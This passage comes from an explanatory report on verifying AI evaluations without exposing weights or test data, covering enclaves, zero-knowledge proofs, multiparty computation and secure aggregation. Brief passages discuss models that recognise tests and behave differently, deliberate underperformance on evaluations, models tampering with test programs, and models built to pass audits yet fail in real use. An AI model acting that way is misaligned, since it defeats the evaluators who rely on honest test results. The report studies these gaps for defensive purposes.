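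A user who gets a harmful answer could show it to a regulator as proof that the audited model produced it. The third stage also checks whether a provider has substituted another model more directly than comparing samples of answers does, since such comparisons can only suggest a substitution. But it requires the provider to serve the public from enclaves all the time.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They used Amazon's enclaves, which at the time ran only on ordinary processors, and compressed the weights to four bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, both with and without an enclave. The table includes the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model produces toxic answers.

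| | Enclave, four processor cores | No enclave, four processor cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which more than doubled the cost. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. By the prices in the table, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which is the figure for an ordinary processor with no enclave.

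The model scored about the same on MMLU with and without the enclave, but 7.5 points lower than on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compressed weights and a shorter limit on the text the model could process. They suggest that a developer could audit the compressed copy and offer the original to the public, using the first stage's attestation to show that the copy came from the original. But the two might still behave differently, so an evaluator would need to test both or report the result as applying only to the copy.

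In the prototype, Amazon both made the secure hardware and ran the data centre. Users who don't want to rely on one company could repeat the audit in enclaves from several companies, and trust the result if they trust at least one of those companies. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any enclave could expose both.

### Reading a model's activations in an enclave

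Tlaie and Farrell argued that outside evaluators need more than a model's answers. Tlaie later worked with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, to measure the overhead of reading a large model's internal activations inside an enclave. They ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and copied out the activations with vllm-lens, a public tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

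In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the enclave increased the running time by 33% to 38%. They work with Tinfoil, which provided the enclaves and sells this kind of service. They attribute the whole range to GLM-5.1, but their table gives 33.4% for that model and 38.3% for what seems to be another one. When GLM-5.1 only answered prompts, without tools, the enclave added 6.7%.

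The enclave's overhead rises with vllm-lens because the tool turns off a shortcut for sending instructions to the GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions, which the computer's main processor sends to the GPU. To save time, the software that runs the model normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. A replay skips the extra code that copies out the activations, so vllm-lens turns the recording off, and the processor has to send every instruction separately. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the two chips, which slows each exchange. With the recording off and no tool attached, the enclave's overhead was still 33.1%, so the copying itself accounts for only a few percentage points.

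These percentages compare the same task with and without an enclave, so they exclude the larger slowdown from turning the recording off. In the table, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, and the same run with vllm-lens but no enclave took 1.567 seconds. With both vllm-lens and the enclave, it took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the ordinary run. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recording off only for the layers that an evaluator wants to study.

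Few other measurements exist for models this large. Tinfoil (2026) looked for published figures in June and found almost none for enclaves spanning several GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. It found none for Blackwell, the next generation, although NVIDIA described Blackwell's speed as nearly identical with and without encryption. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU, and its organisers say their next step is clusters of many machines.

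Reading activations also creates a security problem that faster hardware won't solve. The weights stay in the enclave, but an evaluator who could take out unlimited activations might be able to work out a lot about them. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement, with a standard set of measurements that evaluators may request and a controlled route for exporting the results. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for use, but developers and evaluators still need to build and test the layer that would control the measurements.

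### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around enclaves. One kind of attack uses a side channel, which is information that escapes through something other than the program's output, such as how long a step takes or how the encrypted memory changes. Other attacks interrupt the enclave at chosen moments, or make the processor treat two memory addresses as one. Many of these attacks need control of the machine or physical access to it. An enclave is supposed to protect against the data centre's owner, who has both.

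Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. An attestation shows which firmware version a machine is running, so the parties can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix. This helps only after somebody has reported the flaw, and it can't recover weights or questions that an attacker has already copied.

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, notes these vulnerabilities and the lack of security certifications, but still considers the technology a significant extra layer of defence. It hinders attacks by the machine's operator and by other customers on the same machine. The same view seems reasonable for evaluations. An enclave clearly protects the questions better than sending them to the developer in readable form, but the parties should not treat it as unbreakable.

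The developer usually has more to lose from a security flaw than the evaluator. Leaked questions can ruin a benchmark, but leaked weights can expose a model that was very expensive to train. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars in 2025. They add that governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. Developers therefore have a reason to insist on using their own data centres, as Google did, even though evaluators would be better protected elsewhere.

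Larger models may also bring new leaks. The 2024 pilot's organisers warn that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal something about a model's design. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose stronger physical protection, with each AI chip in a sealed case that wipes its secrets if anyone tampers with it. They want the design to be open to inspection and to resist attacks by governments, but several technical problems remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some secure evaluation systems that are already possible are not yet in use.

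### What an attestation proves

If the hardware is sound and both sides have checked the code, an attestation shows which computation ran on which model. The evaluator can then be sure that the developer did not change the model's answers before passing them on or swap in another model halfway through. That would rule out the kind of answer-swapping that Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated.

The attestation would look just as convincing if the test were bad. Fifty badly chosen questions with a faulty grader would produce a correctly signed but misleading score. A model that recognises tests by their format can also do so inside an enclave. A developer could also train its model to underperform on evaluations, and Petrie and colleagues describe designing evaluations that still work in that case as a very difficult open problem. They suggest hardware could one day verify that no such training took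 place, but doing this without exposing private information would also be very hard.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help test models skilled at hacking. They write that if the model tampered with the test program, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the measurements they describe take place as the software loads, so a later change, like an administrator logging in later, would go undetected unless the enclave kept checking.

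An enclave also does not show whether a model was trained on test questions. The reserved AILuminate prompts had never gone through any model, so no developer could have collected them from earlier tests. But MLCommons has published 1,200 other prompts from the same benchmark, and a model trained on those might look safer on the reserved prompts than it is in real use. Keeping the reserved prompts secret would not reveal this, and the evaluator in the pilot could not see the training data.

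The evaluator could ask to search the training data in an enclave as well. The attestation would then show that the agreed search ran on a file with a particular hash, which is more than OpenMined's demonstration with EleutherAI could establish. It would not show that the model had trained on that file. Showing that would require the developer either to train the model in enclaves that recorded the input data and the resulting weights, or to supply a cryptographic proof linking the data to the weights.

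## Cryptographic proofs and encrypted computation of test results

An enclave protects both sides only if the chip's manufacturer is honest and nobody has found a new way to break into it. Cryptographic methods rely instead on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With these methods, a developer can prove that a hidden model earned a certain score, or the developer and the evaluator can compute the score together without revealing their inputs to each other. Attestation takes much less computation. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for testing language models on private questions and reports that the overhead is negligible with secure hardware but only "tractable" with cryptography.

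### Proving a score

Suppose a developer wants to convince an evaluator that its model answered 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, without showing anyone the weights. They can proceed as follows:

1. The developer computes a commitment from the weights and some random numbers, and publishes it. This fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The evaluator sends the questions and a grading rule.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions and calculates the score.
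4. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights earn this score under the rule.
5. The evaluator checks the proof with a short program and accepts or rejects the score.

The proof system needs three properties. Completeness means that if the score is true and both sides follow the procedure, the evaluator will accept the proof. Soundness means that a dishonest developer has almost no chance of getting a false score accepted. Zero knowledge means that the evaluator learns nothing about the weights except that the score is true. The proof doesn't hide the test questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model.

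Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation, because the evaluator tests the result at random points. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about a billion steps. The evaluator can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check that

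A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about three million steps. If any entry in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, provided the developer fixed C before learning r. Proofs for language models extend this idea to the whole calculation. They reduce a claim about a table with millions of entries to a claim about a single number, and work backwards from the model's output to its input. The evaluator checks the remaining numbers against the commitments.

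### What proofs cost for language models

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An evaluator could check each proof in under half a second. However, they got these times by timing each part of the calculation separately on made-up numbers and adding the results, not by timing a complete proof of a real model's answers.

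In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) timed complete proofs of a 32-billion-weight model on one GPU. For a 4,096-token text, Sable took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. This was 40 to 64 times faster, per weight and per token, than zkLLM, a 2024 system, but proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

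| System | Weights in the largest model | Length of text | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds, summed from parts | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |

These systems differ in what they prove. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices made in generating it and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, but not for a test that grades whole paragraphs.

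At Sable's prices, proving a model's answers to 10,000 prompts of 4,096 tokens would cost about $640 and occupy one GPU for nearly 11 days. A developer could afford that. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Two tests of this size would therefore reveal a closed model's weights, which is why Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

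The score also belongs to a slightly different model from the one the public normally uses. Proof systems work with integers, but language models normally run on rounded decimals, and the rounding can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. The developer therefore has to convert the model to integers before proving anything about it. The integer version of Solberg's 32-billion-weight model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two other models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems. A developer could avoid the mismatch by offering the integer version to the public. In Solberg's tests, it generated text about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when serving one user at a time, and 79% as fast when serving 32 at a time.

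### Proving where later answers come from

A certified score is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether the certified model is answering. With each answer, the developer can include a proof that the answer came from the weights in the published commitment. The customer can check this proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that proofs about an integer version can't do this for current services, because on long texts the integer version diverges from the version those services run. Such proofs are also slow to produce. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time a normal service takes to read the prompt.

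FlashProve-Next lets the service run its ordinary model. The developer commits to the weights, the hidden instructions placed before each conversation and the rule for choosing words. While the model answers, the service records its intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random selection of the steps was correct to within normal rounding error. If a fraction s of the work is wrong and the program checks k random steps,

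chance of catching the error = 1 − (1 − s)^k

The default settings check 315 steps, in three groups of 105. If half the work in a group were wrong, all 105 checks would pass only once in 2^105 attempts on average. Song sets the number so high because a dishonest provider could keep retrying until it got a selection that missed the errors.

With these settings, the proof reliably catches a provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that replaces just under half the tokens in every reply. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work. Even with 153 checks, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

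### Computing a score together

A hospital testing a vendor's model on patient records may not be able to show the vendor its questions. Secure multiparty computation lets the two sides calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. In one common method, each side splits its numbers into random pieces. Suppose one of the vendor's weights is 7 and the arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 107 counts as 7. The vendor keeps a random number, such as 62, and sends the hospital 45, because 62 + 45 = 107. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the 7.

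The hospital splits its patients' data in the same way. To add two hidden numbers, each side adds the pieces it holds. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers takes extra messages between the two sides. At the end, the two sides combine only their pieces of the score.

Microsoft's *EzPC* describes a trial of software that converts an ordinary model into a program of this kind. Stanford University supplied a 7-million-weight model for detecting lung diseases in chest X-rays, and CARING, a medical imaging research centre, supplied 500 labelled patient images. Neither side could see what the other had supplied.

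Each image took 15 minutes on two ordinary cloud machines, about 3,000 times as long as without encryption. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100. Microsoft points out that running all the images in parallel would have cut the time to 15 minutes, and that the legal agreements for sharing such data often take months. The slowdown is therefore a minor problem for a small model and a few hundred images.

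The overhead matters much more for language models. Solberg's model has over 4,000 times as many weights as the X-ray model, and a language model has to run again for every token it writes. Researchers have applied encrypted methods to language models, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that the overhead is still significant. Much of it comes from the messages the parties exchange.

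If the model has already made its predictions, the encrypted calculation can leave the model out. A developer might have predictions for thousands of people, while a government agency knows their ethnicity. *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, by the US government technology team xD, demonstrates how two such parties can use a public protocol called Private Join and Compute to calculate the model's performance for each group without either revealing individual records.

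Joint computation hides the inputs but doesn't check them. A vendor could enter a better model than the one it sells unless the calculation also checks the weights against a published commitment. The simplest protocols are also secure only if both sides follow the steps, and protecting against a side that deviates takes more computation.

### A valid proof of a misleading score

A proof of a test score covers one model and one particular set of questions, but the evaluator usually wants to know how the model will do on questions it has not yet received. Luck and colleagues built a model to score over 99% on a known audit set but under 30% on fresh data. A valid proof could certify the first score, since it is accurate for the audit set.

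In an example from Luck and colleagues, an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims could pass an accuracy audit with a model that wrongly rejects most new claims. For fairness, they produced models with almost no gap between men and women on the audit set but nearly the largest possible gap on new data. Knowing only a small part of the audit set was often enough to pass the audit. An additional proof that the developer had trained the model correctly would not have exposed the problem, and common statistical tests often found no difference between the training data and the audit data.

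Most of these experiments used decision trees and tables of personal data, with only preliminary tests on neural networks, so they don't show how easily a developer could do this with a large language model. But the gap doesn't depend on the kind of model. The language models that Schaeffer's group trained on many copies of a mathematics test also did very well on the original questions and failed on reworded ones.

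Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. In three of the six, it was unclear when the developer would see the audit data, but the suggested datasets were public, so a developer could study them beforehand. Two of the three resilient schemes keep checking the model's answers to real customers after release.

### Fixing the model before choosing the questions

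The gap can be closed by keeping the test data independent of the model and its training data. To do this, the developer first commits to the model, the evaluator then draws fresh questions at random from the relevant population, and the developer proves its score on them. By the time the developer sees the questions, it can no longer change the model to suit them. Liang's group uses the same order in zkLLMPoT.

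The evaluator also has to allow for chance, since a good model may do badly on an unlucky sample. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t. Luck and colleagues have the evaluator add a margin m and pass any model whose measured error rate is at most t + m. For n questions, they show that

- a model with a true error rate of at most t fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nm²), and
- a model with a true error rate above t + 2m passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nm²).

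With 10,000 questions and a margin of 0.02, both probabilities are below 0.1%. With a limit of 5%, the evaluator would pass models that got up to 7% of the questions wrong, and could be confident that their true error rate was at most 9%. Halving the margin to 0.01 requires 40,000 questions.

These numbers are large when each question needs its own proof. The evaluator also needs new questions for the next audit, because questions lose their value once the developer has seen them. Joint computation reduces this problem by hiding the questions from the developer. In either case, the result applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. A committed model can still recognise a test by its format and behave differently in real use.

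### Letting the developer do most of the grading

Grading can cost more than running the model, particularly when it requires a doctor or another expert. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of the grading to the developer without trusting it. The auditor must be able to query the model, but neither side needs to produce a cryptographic proof.

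Let g be the smallest error in the developer's claim that the auditor wants to be sure of catching. The developer evaluates a number of answers proportional to 1/g², and the auditor evaluates a number proportional to 1/g. Halving g therefore quadruples the developer's work but only doubles the auditor's.

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gets 20% of medical questions wrong, and the auditor wants to catch the claim if the true rate is more than two percentage points higher or lower. Then g is 0.02. The simplest version of the method works like this:

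1. With the model already fixed, the auditor draws 73,778 random questions and sends them to the developer. The number comes from the formula 8 ln(2/0.05)/g².
2. The developer runs the model, grades every answer and returns the full list of marks.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the share marked wrong is below 19% or above 21%.
4. The auditor picks 598 of the questions at random, runs the model on them and grades the answers itself. If any mark differs from the developer's, it rejects the claim.

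If the true rate is above 22%, the sample will almost always contain more than 21.5% wrong answers. A list that passes step 3 marks at most 21% of them wrong, so at least one mark in 200 must be false. The chance that 598 random checks miss every false mark is about 5%. Including the chance of an unusual sample, a false claim gets through at most 10% of the time.

An auditor working alone would need to grade about 6,000 answers to detect the same difference, according to a standard sample-size calculation. The method therefore cuts the auditor's grading by about 90%, but total grading rises twelvefold. It makes sense when the developer has much more money than the auditor, or when many auditors can share the developer's work. The reduction is smaller for a less precise claim. With a g of 0.1, the auditor would grade 119 answers with the developer's help and about 250 without it.

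The auditor still has to collect all 73,778 questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that, with data from real use, the number of fresh questions must generally grow in proportion to 1/g², whatever help the developer gives. Artificial questions avoid this requirement. The auditor and developer can agree on a program that generates questions from random numbers, fix the model, and then take the random numbers from a later public event such as a lottery draw. The developer grades the answers once, and any number of auditors can check the grades. But the result applies only to the artificial questions, which may represent small groups of people badly.

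The method also helps little with rare failures. If a developer claims that its model never fails in a certain way, an auditor working alone can test the claim with about 3/g queries, by the rule of three, which is already proportional to 1/g.

### Which behaviours fit a provable statement

A developer can prove a claim about behaviour only if both sides can write the behaviour as a calculation. The table combines examples from Liang's and Couteau's groups.

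| Behaviour | Statement to prove | What decides each case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers that match the key | Correct labels |
| Fairness | The difference between two groups' rates of "yes" decisions | Each person's group and the model's decision |
| Calibration | Of the patients given a 30% risk, about 30% had the outcome | Recorded outcomes |
| Robustness | The share of answers that change when the input changes slightly | Comparison of two outputs |
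| Memorisation | The probability the model assigns to a particular record | The model's own probabilities |
| Refusal | The probability the model assigns to set refusals | The model's own probabilities |
| Harmfulness or usefulness | The share of answers that graders mark as harmful or useful | People or a model judge |

Most of these statements depend on a few simple rates. Accuracy requires one. Comparing how often two groups get a "yes" decision requires four, because each group needs both its share of the population and the share of the population that belongs to the group and got a "yes". If one group is rare, the evaluator needs a much larger sample to measure its rates precisely.

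A number that is easy to prove may be a poor measure of the behaviour. For example, a model can assign a low probability to a fixed refusal phrase because it refuses in other words. A model judge can grade the full answer instead, and because the judge's grading is also a calculation, a developer could prove that a particular judge marked 12 of 1,000 answers as harmful. The developer would then have to prove the judge's calculations as well, and the proof would not show that the judge's grades were correct.

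When people do the grading, honest developers and auditors will sometimes disagree. In the medical example, a single disagreement would make an honest claim fail. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a version that tolerates some mismatches, as long as g is more than twice the average disagreement. If two teams of graders disagree on 5% of answers, the auditor can only test for errors of more than ten percentage points. A certificate for accuracy on arithmetic can therefore be much more precise than one for harmfulness. A proof also cannot cover behaviours that nobody has thought to look for, because there is no statement to prove.

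### Proofs about training

A developer could also prove that it produced the committed weights by running a particular training program on a committed dataset. An evaluator could then search that dataset, in an enclave or by remote query, knowing that the model had trained on it. If the developer claims that training was differentially private, such a proof could in principle confirm the claimed epsilon, whereas a privacy audit can only refute it.

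Proofs of training are far too slow for large models, because the developer has to prove every step. Liang and colleagues collected the proving times of earlier systems. Kaizen, tested on an image classifier with about 10 million weights, needed 882 seconds for each step, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years to prove. Confidential-DPproof, which covers differentially private training, took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights. The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the system avoids the delay by proving only how the finished model performs, so its proofs don't show what data the developer used.

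Even if a proof of training took little compute, the developer would still choose the data. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could have a valid certificate from a scheme like Confidential-DPproof and still protect some people much less than its epsilon implied, because the guarantee depends on facts about the data that the proof doesn't check. The commit-first procedure doesn't solve this, since it relies on the auditor drawing new test questions, and the auditor has no way to draw the training set. One possible remedy is for each person to sign their own record digitally, so that the developer can prove the records came from people independent of it. Luck and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of manipulation.

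## Combining evaluation results from many data holders with secure aggregation

A model's test result at one hospital may not hold at another, as the varied scores of the first Epic sepsis model suggested. An evaluator who wants a result for many hospitals, or for millions of phones, usually can't collect all their records in one place. In federated evaluation, the evaluator instead sends the model to the data holders. Each holder runs the model on its own records, computes the scores and returns only those.

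Scores can be sensitive too. A hospital may not want others to know that a model does badly on its patients, and a score from a single phone describes one person. With secure aggregation, the evaluator can calculate the total of the holders' numbers without seeing any individual holder's number.

### Sending the model to the hospitals

MedPerf is an open platform for the federated evaluation of medical AI. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how a test works:

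1. A committee, such as a group of clinicians or a regulator, defines the task. It supplies one program that converts each hospital's records to a common format and checks them, and another that scores predictions.
2. Developers submit their models as packaged programs.
3. Each hospital prepares and labels its own data. It registers a description of the dataset, but the data stay where they are.
4. The hospital downloads the models, reviews them and runs them on its own machines.
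5. The hospital looks at the results and decides whether to upload them.

MedPerf's largest reported use was the FeTS challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours in scans, which tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. According to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), MedPerf supports only evaluation and can't train models across hospitals. Evaluation is also less risky than training, since, as Karargyris and colleagues point out, scores contain far less information than the weight updates hospitals would send during training. A hospital can also run the test without a network connection, which makes it easier to see exactly what information would leave the hospital.

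The arrangement protects the hospitals' data better than it protects the developer's model, because each hospital receives a copy of the model. Karargyris and colleagues left technical protection for models to future versions of MedPerf. MedPerf can also test a model that developers offer only as an online service, but the hospital then has to send patients' data to that service.

Each hospital uploads its results to MedPerf's server separately, so a hospital with a bad score has to trust the people who run the test to handle it carefully.

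### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose three hospitals test the same model. Hospital A finds 12 errors in 200 cases, hospital B finds 7 in 100, and hospital C finds 31 in 300. They are willing to reveal the overall error rate but not their individual rates.

*LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard solution. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its error count, and the other subtracts it from its own. For example, A and B might choose 417, A and C 268, and B and C 905. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,050 counts as 50.

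| Hospital | Errors | Calculation | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 + 417 + 268 | 697 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 417 + 905 | 495 |
| C | 31 | 31 − 268 − 905 | 858 |

The three numbers add up to 2,050, which counts as 50. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The hospitals do the same for their case counts, using new masks, and the server gets a total of 600. The evaluator can then calculate an error rate of 50 in 600, or 8.3%, but can't tell that hospital C's rate was 10.3%. The 858 that C sent doesn't reveal its error count, because any count could have produced that number with different masks.

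The hospitals can agree on masks without meeting. Each one publishes a public key and keeps a private key. Hospital A combines its private key with B's public key, and B combines its private key with A's public key. Both get the same secret number, which the server can't calculate. A program then expands this number into as many masks as the two hospitals need. Real systems also use much larger numbers. The system in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which combines model updates from hospitals' brain recordings, wraps around at 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

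Three participants are too few for strong protection. Hospital A can subtract its own 12 errors from the total and learn that the other two counted 38 errors in 400 cases. If A and B share their results, they can calculate C's exactly. Designers can make the protocol withstand a chosen number of colluding participants, but no protocol can hide C's count from people who know the total and everyone else's counts.

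### When a hospital drops out

If hospital C loses its connection before sending its number, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel. The server has 697 + 495, which counts as 192 because sums wrap around at 1,000, although A and B made only 19 errors. The other 173 comes from those masks, since 268 + 905 counts as 173.

To prepare for this, each hospital splits its private key into pieces at the start and gives them to the others. One piece is useless alone, but two are enough to rebuild the key. A and B send their pieces of C's key to the server, which rebuilds the key, calculates C's two masks and subtracts them to get 19.

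This repair creates a new risk if C was only slow, because its 858 may arrive after the server has calculated C's masks, and the server could then uncover the 31. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask, which only it knows in full, and distributes pieces of that mask to the others too. The other hospitals help the server remove the second mask of a hospital that reported, or rebuild the key of one that dropped out, but never both for the same hospital.

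In the original protocol, the server's work grows roughly with the square of the number of participants. LightSecAgg, designed by So and colleagues, has the server rebuild one combined mask for all the remaining participants, however many have dropped out. In training experiments with up to 200 users, it was 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as the original. The speedup probably matters less for evaluation, because a hospital masks a handful of counts instead of the thousands or millions of numbers in a model update.

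### Subtracting one total from another

Secure aggregation protects the inputs to one total, but not to a series of totals. Suppose the three hospitals publish a combined total of 50 errors in 600 cases. Hospital C then leaves the group, and the other two publish a total of 19 errors in 300 cases, using the same data they contributed before. Anyone can subtract the second total from the first and find C's 31 errors in 300 cases.

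The evaluator can work out one hospital's error count even without a total for the whole group. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) gives an example in which three users take part in pairs. With the hospitals' numbers, A and B have 19 errors together, B and C have 38, and A and C have 43. These add up to 100 and count every hospital twice, so the three have 50 errors in total. Subtracting the 19 from A and B leaves 31 for C.

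In larger groups, an attacker may have to solve many such equations together. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes an attack that can use many totals, and records of how often each user took part, to work out which rounds each user joined and reconstruct their individual contributions. Both papers deal with model updates, but the subtraction also works for error counts, especially if a hospital tests successive versions of a model on the same patients.

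One defence is to keep participants in fixed groups that always report together, so that subtraction reveals at most a group's total. However, if one member is offline, the others have to wait. Another defence is to add noise to the totals.

### Which measures add up

A secure sum is enough to calculate many common measures if each holder reports counts rather than percentages. Averaging the three hospitals' error rates gives 7.8% instead of the correct 8.3%, because it gives hospital B's 100 cases as much weight as hospital C's 300. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) shows that an evaluator can calculate accuracy, precision and recall exactly from totals.

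AUROC is harder. It compares every patient who has a condition with every patient who doesn't, and the two may be in different hospitals. Cormode and Markov's solution is to divide the model's scores into bands. Each hospital counts its patients with and without the condition in each band, and secure aggregation adds up the counts. If band i contains pᵢ patients with the condition and nᵢ without it, and the totals are P and N, then

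AUROC ≈ (1/PN) × Σ pᵢ × (patients without the condition in lower bands + ½nᵢ)

Suppose the low, middle and high bands contain 1, 3 and 6 patients with sepsis, and 60, 30 and 10 without. The estimate is (1 × 30 + 3 × 75 + 6 × 95) / 1,000, or 0.825. The true value could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.93, because the counts don't show who scored higher within a band. More bands narrow the range. With 50 bands that each hold the same number of patients, the error is at most 0.01, but the hospitals need an extra round of counting to set the boundaries.

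Hospitals can also encrypt their counts so that a central computer can calculate with them without decrypting them. In *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), each party counts its true and false positives at a series of thresholds and encrypts quantities derived from them. The central computer combines these into a numerator and denominator, masks both with random numbers and sends them back. The parties decrypt them and remove the masking to get an approximate AUROC.

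| Measure | What each holder reports | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision, recall | Numbers of right and wrong "yes" and "no" answers | None |
| Average score | The sum of the scores and the number of cases | None |
| Gap between two groups | The same counts for each group | Agreeing who belongs to each group |
| Calibration | Patients and outcomes in each band of predicted risk | Choosing bands; collecting many cases |
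| AUROC | Patients with and without the condition in each score band | Choosing bands; accepting a small error |
| Median | Cases in each band, or below a trial value | Fine bands or several rounds |
| Worst result | Cases below a limit | Choosing the limit in advance |
| Written findings | Cases in each category | Agreeing on categories first |

Secure aggregation loses the most information from written findings, because it combines results by summing them and text cannot be summed. For example, a radiologist might notice that a model mistakes surgical scars for tumours. The hospitals could agree to count such cases, but only after somebody had reported the problem, so secure aggregation is better for measuring known failures than for discovering new ones.

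### False reports and fake participants

Masks also hide false reports. If hospital C reported no errors in its 300 cases, the overall error rate would fall from 8.3% to 3.2%. If it instead added 1,000 invented cases that the model got right, the rate would fall to 3.1%. Because the arithmetic wraps around, C could also enter 981 errors, which works like −19, and bring the total to zero.

*SAFELearning* (2021) raises this problem for training, where an attacker can submit any values because the server can't see individual updates. An evaluator who receives separate scores can ask a hospital why its error rate is zero. With secure aggregation, a hospital could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its error count lies between zero and its number of cases. This would rule out the error count of −19, but not the false zero or the invented cases.

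Hospitals can also distort a total by accident, for example by defining sepsis differently from one another. MedPerf reduces this risk by giving every site the same programs for preparing data and scoring predictions, but each site still labels its own cases.

On phones, one person could pretend to be thousands of users and outweigh the real ones. Fake participants also threaten privacy, because a server operator who controls 99 of the 100 phones in a group can subtract their numbers from the total to learn the last phone's number. Phone companies can require each device to prove it is genuine, as Apple does, which makes fakes more expensive, but somebody could still feed false data to a real phone.

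### Apple's tests on phones

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system at Apple. Phones stored a sample of their users' interactions, downloaded evaluation tasks, and ran them only while charging, idle and on an unmetered network. The server removed user and device identifiers but kept each phone's result, without using secure aggregation. The engineers considered this a smaller risk than storing individual model updates, because a few scores contain much less information than an update.

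One task was to measure errors in speech recognition. This normally requires a person to transcribe each recording, but the recordings never left the phones, so Apple used another model to estimate how many words the recogniser got wrong. The estimated error rate was 12.1% on 3,654 requests that people had transcribed, close to the actual rate of 12.0%. It was 13.1% on 300,000 requests that stayed on the phones. The engineers traced the difference to the transcribed set, from which Apple had removed recordings that contained only background noise. The federated test therefore reflected ordinary use better, although nobody could check its estimates by listening to the recordings.

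The federated test was less reliable with fewer requests. The estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests and settled near 13% only with 100,000 or more, largely because the estimates for individual recordings were noisy.

Apple also used scores from phones to tune its news recommendations. The new settings from one run cut prediction error on the phones by 86%, and those from another cut it by 23%. In live trials, daily article views rose by 1.98% and 1.87% respectively. The two runs defined a successful recommendation differently, so the error figures aren't directly comparable, but a large improvement in a federated score may make little difference to users.

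### Averages that hide a bad result

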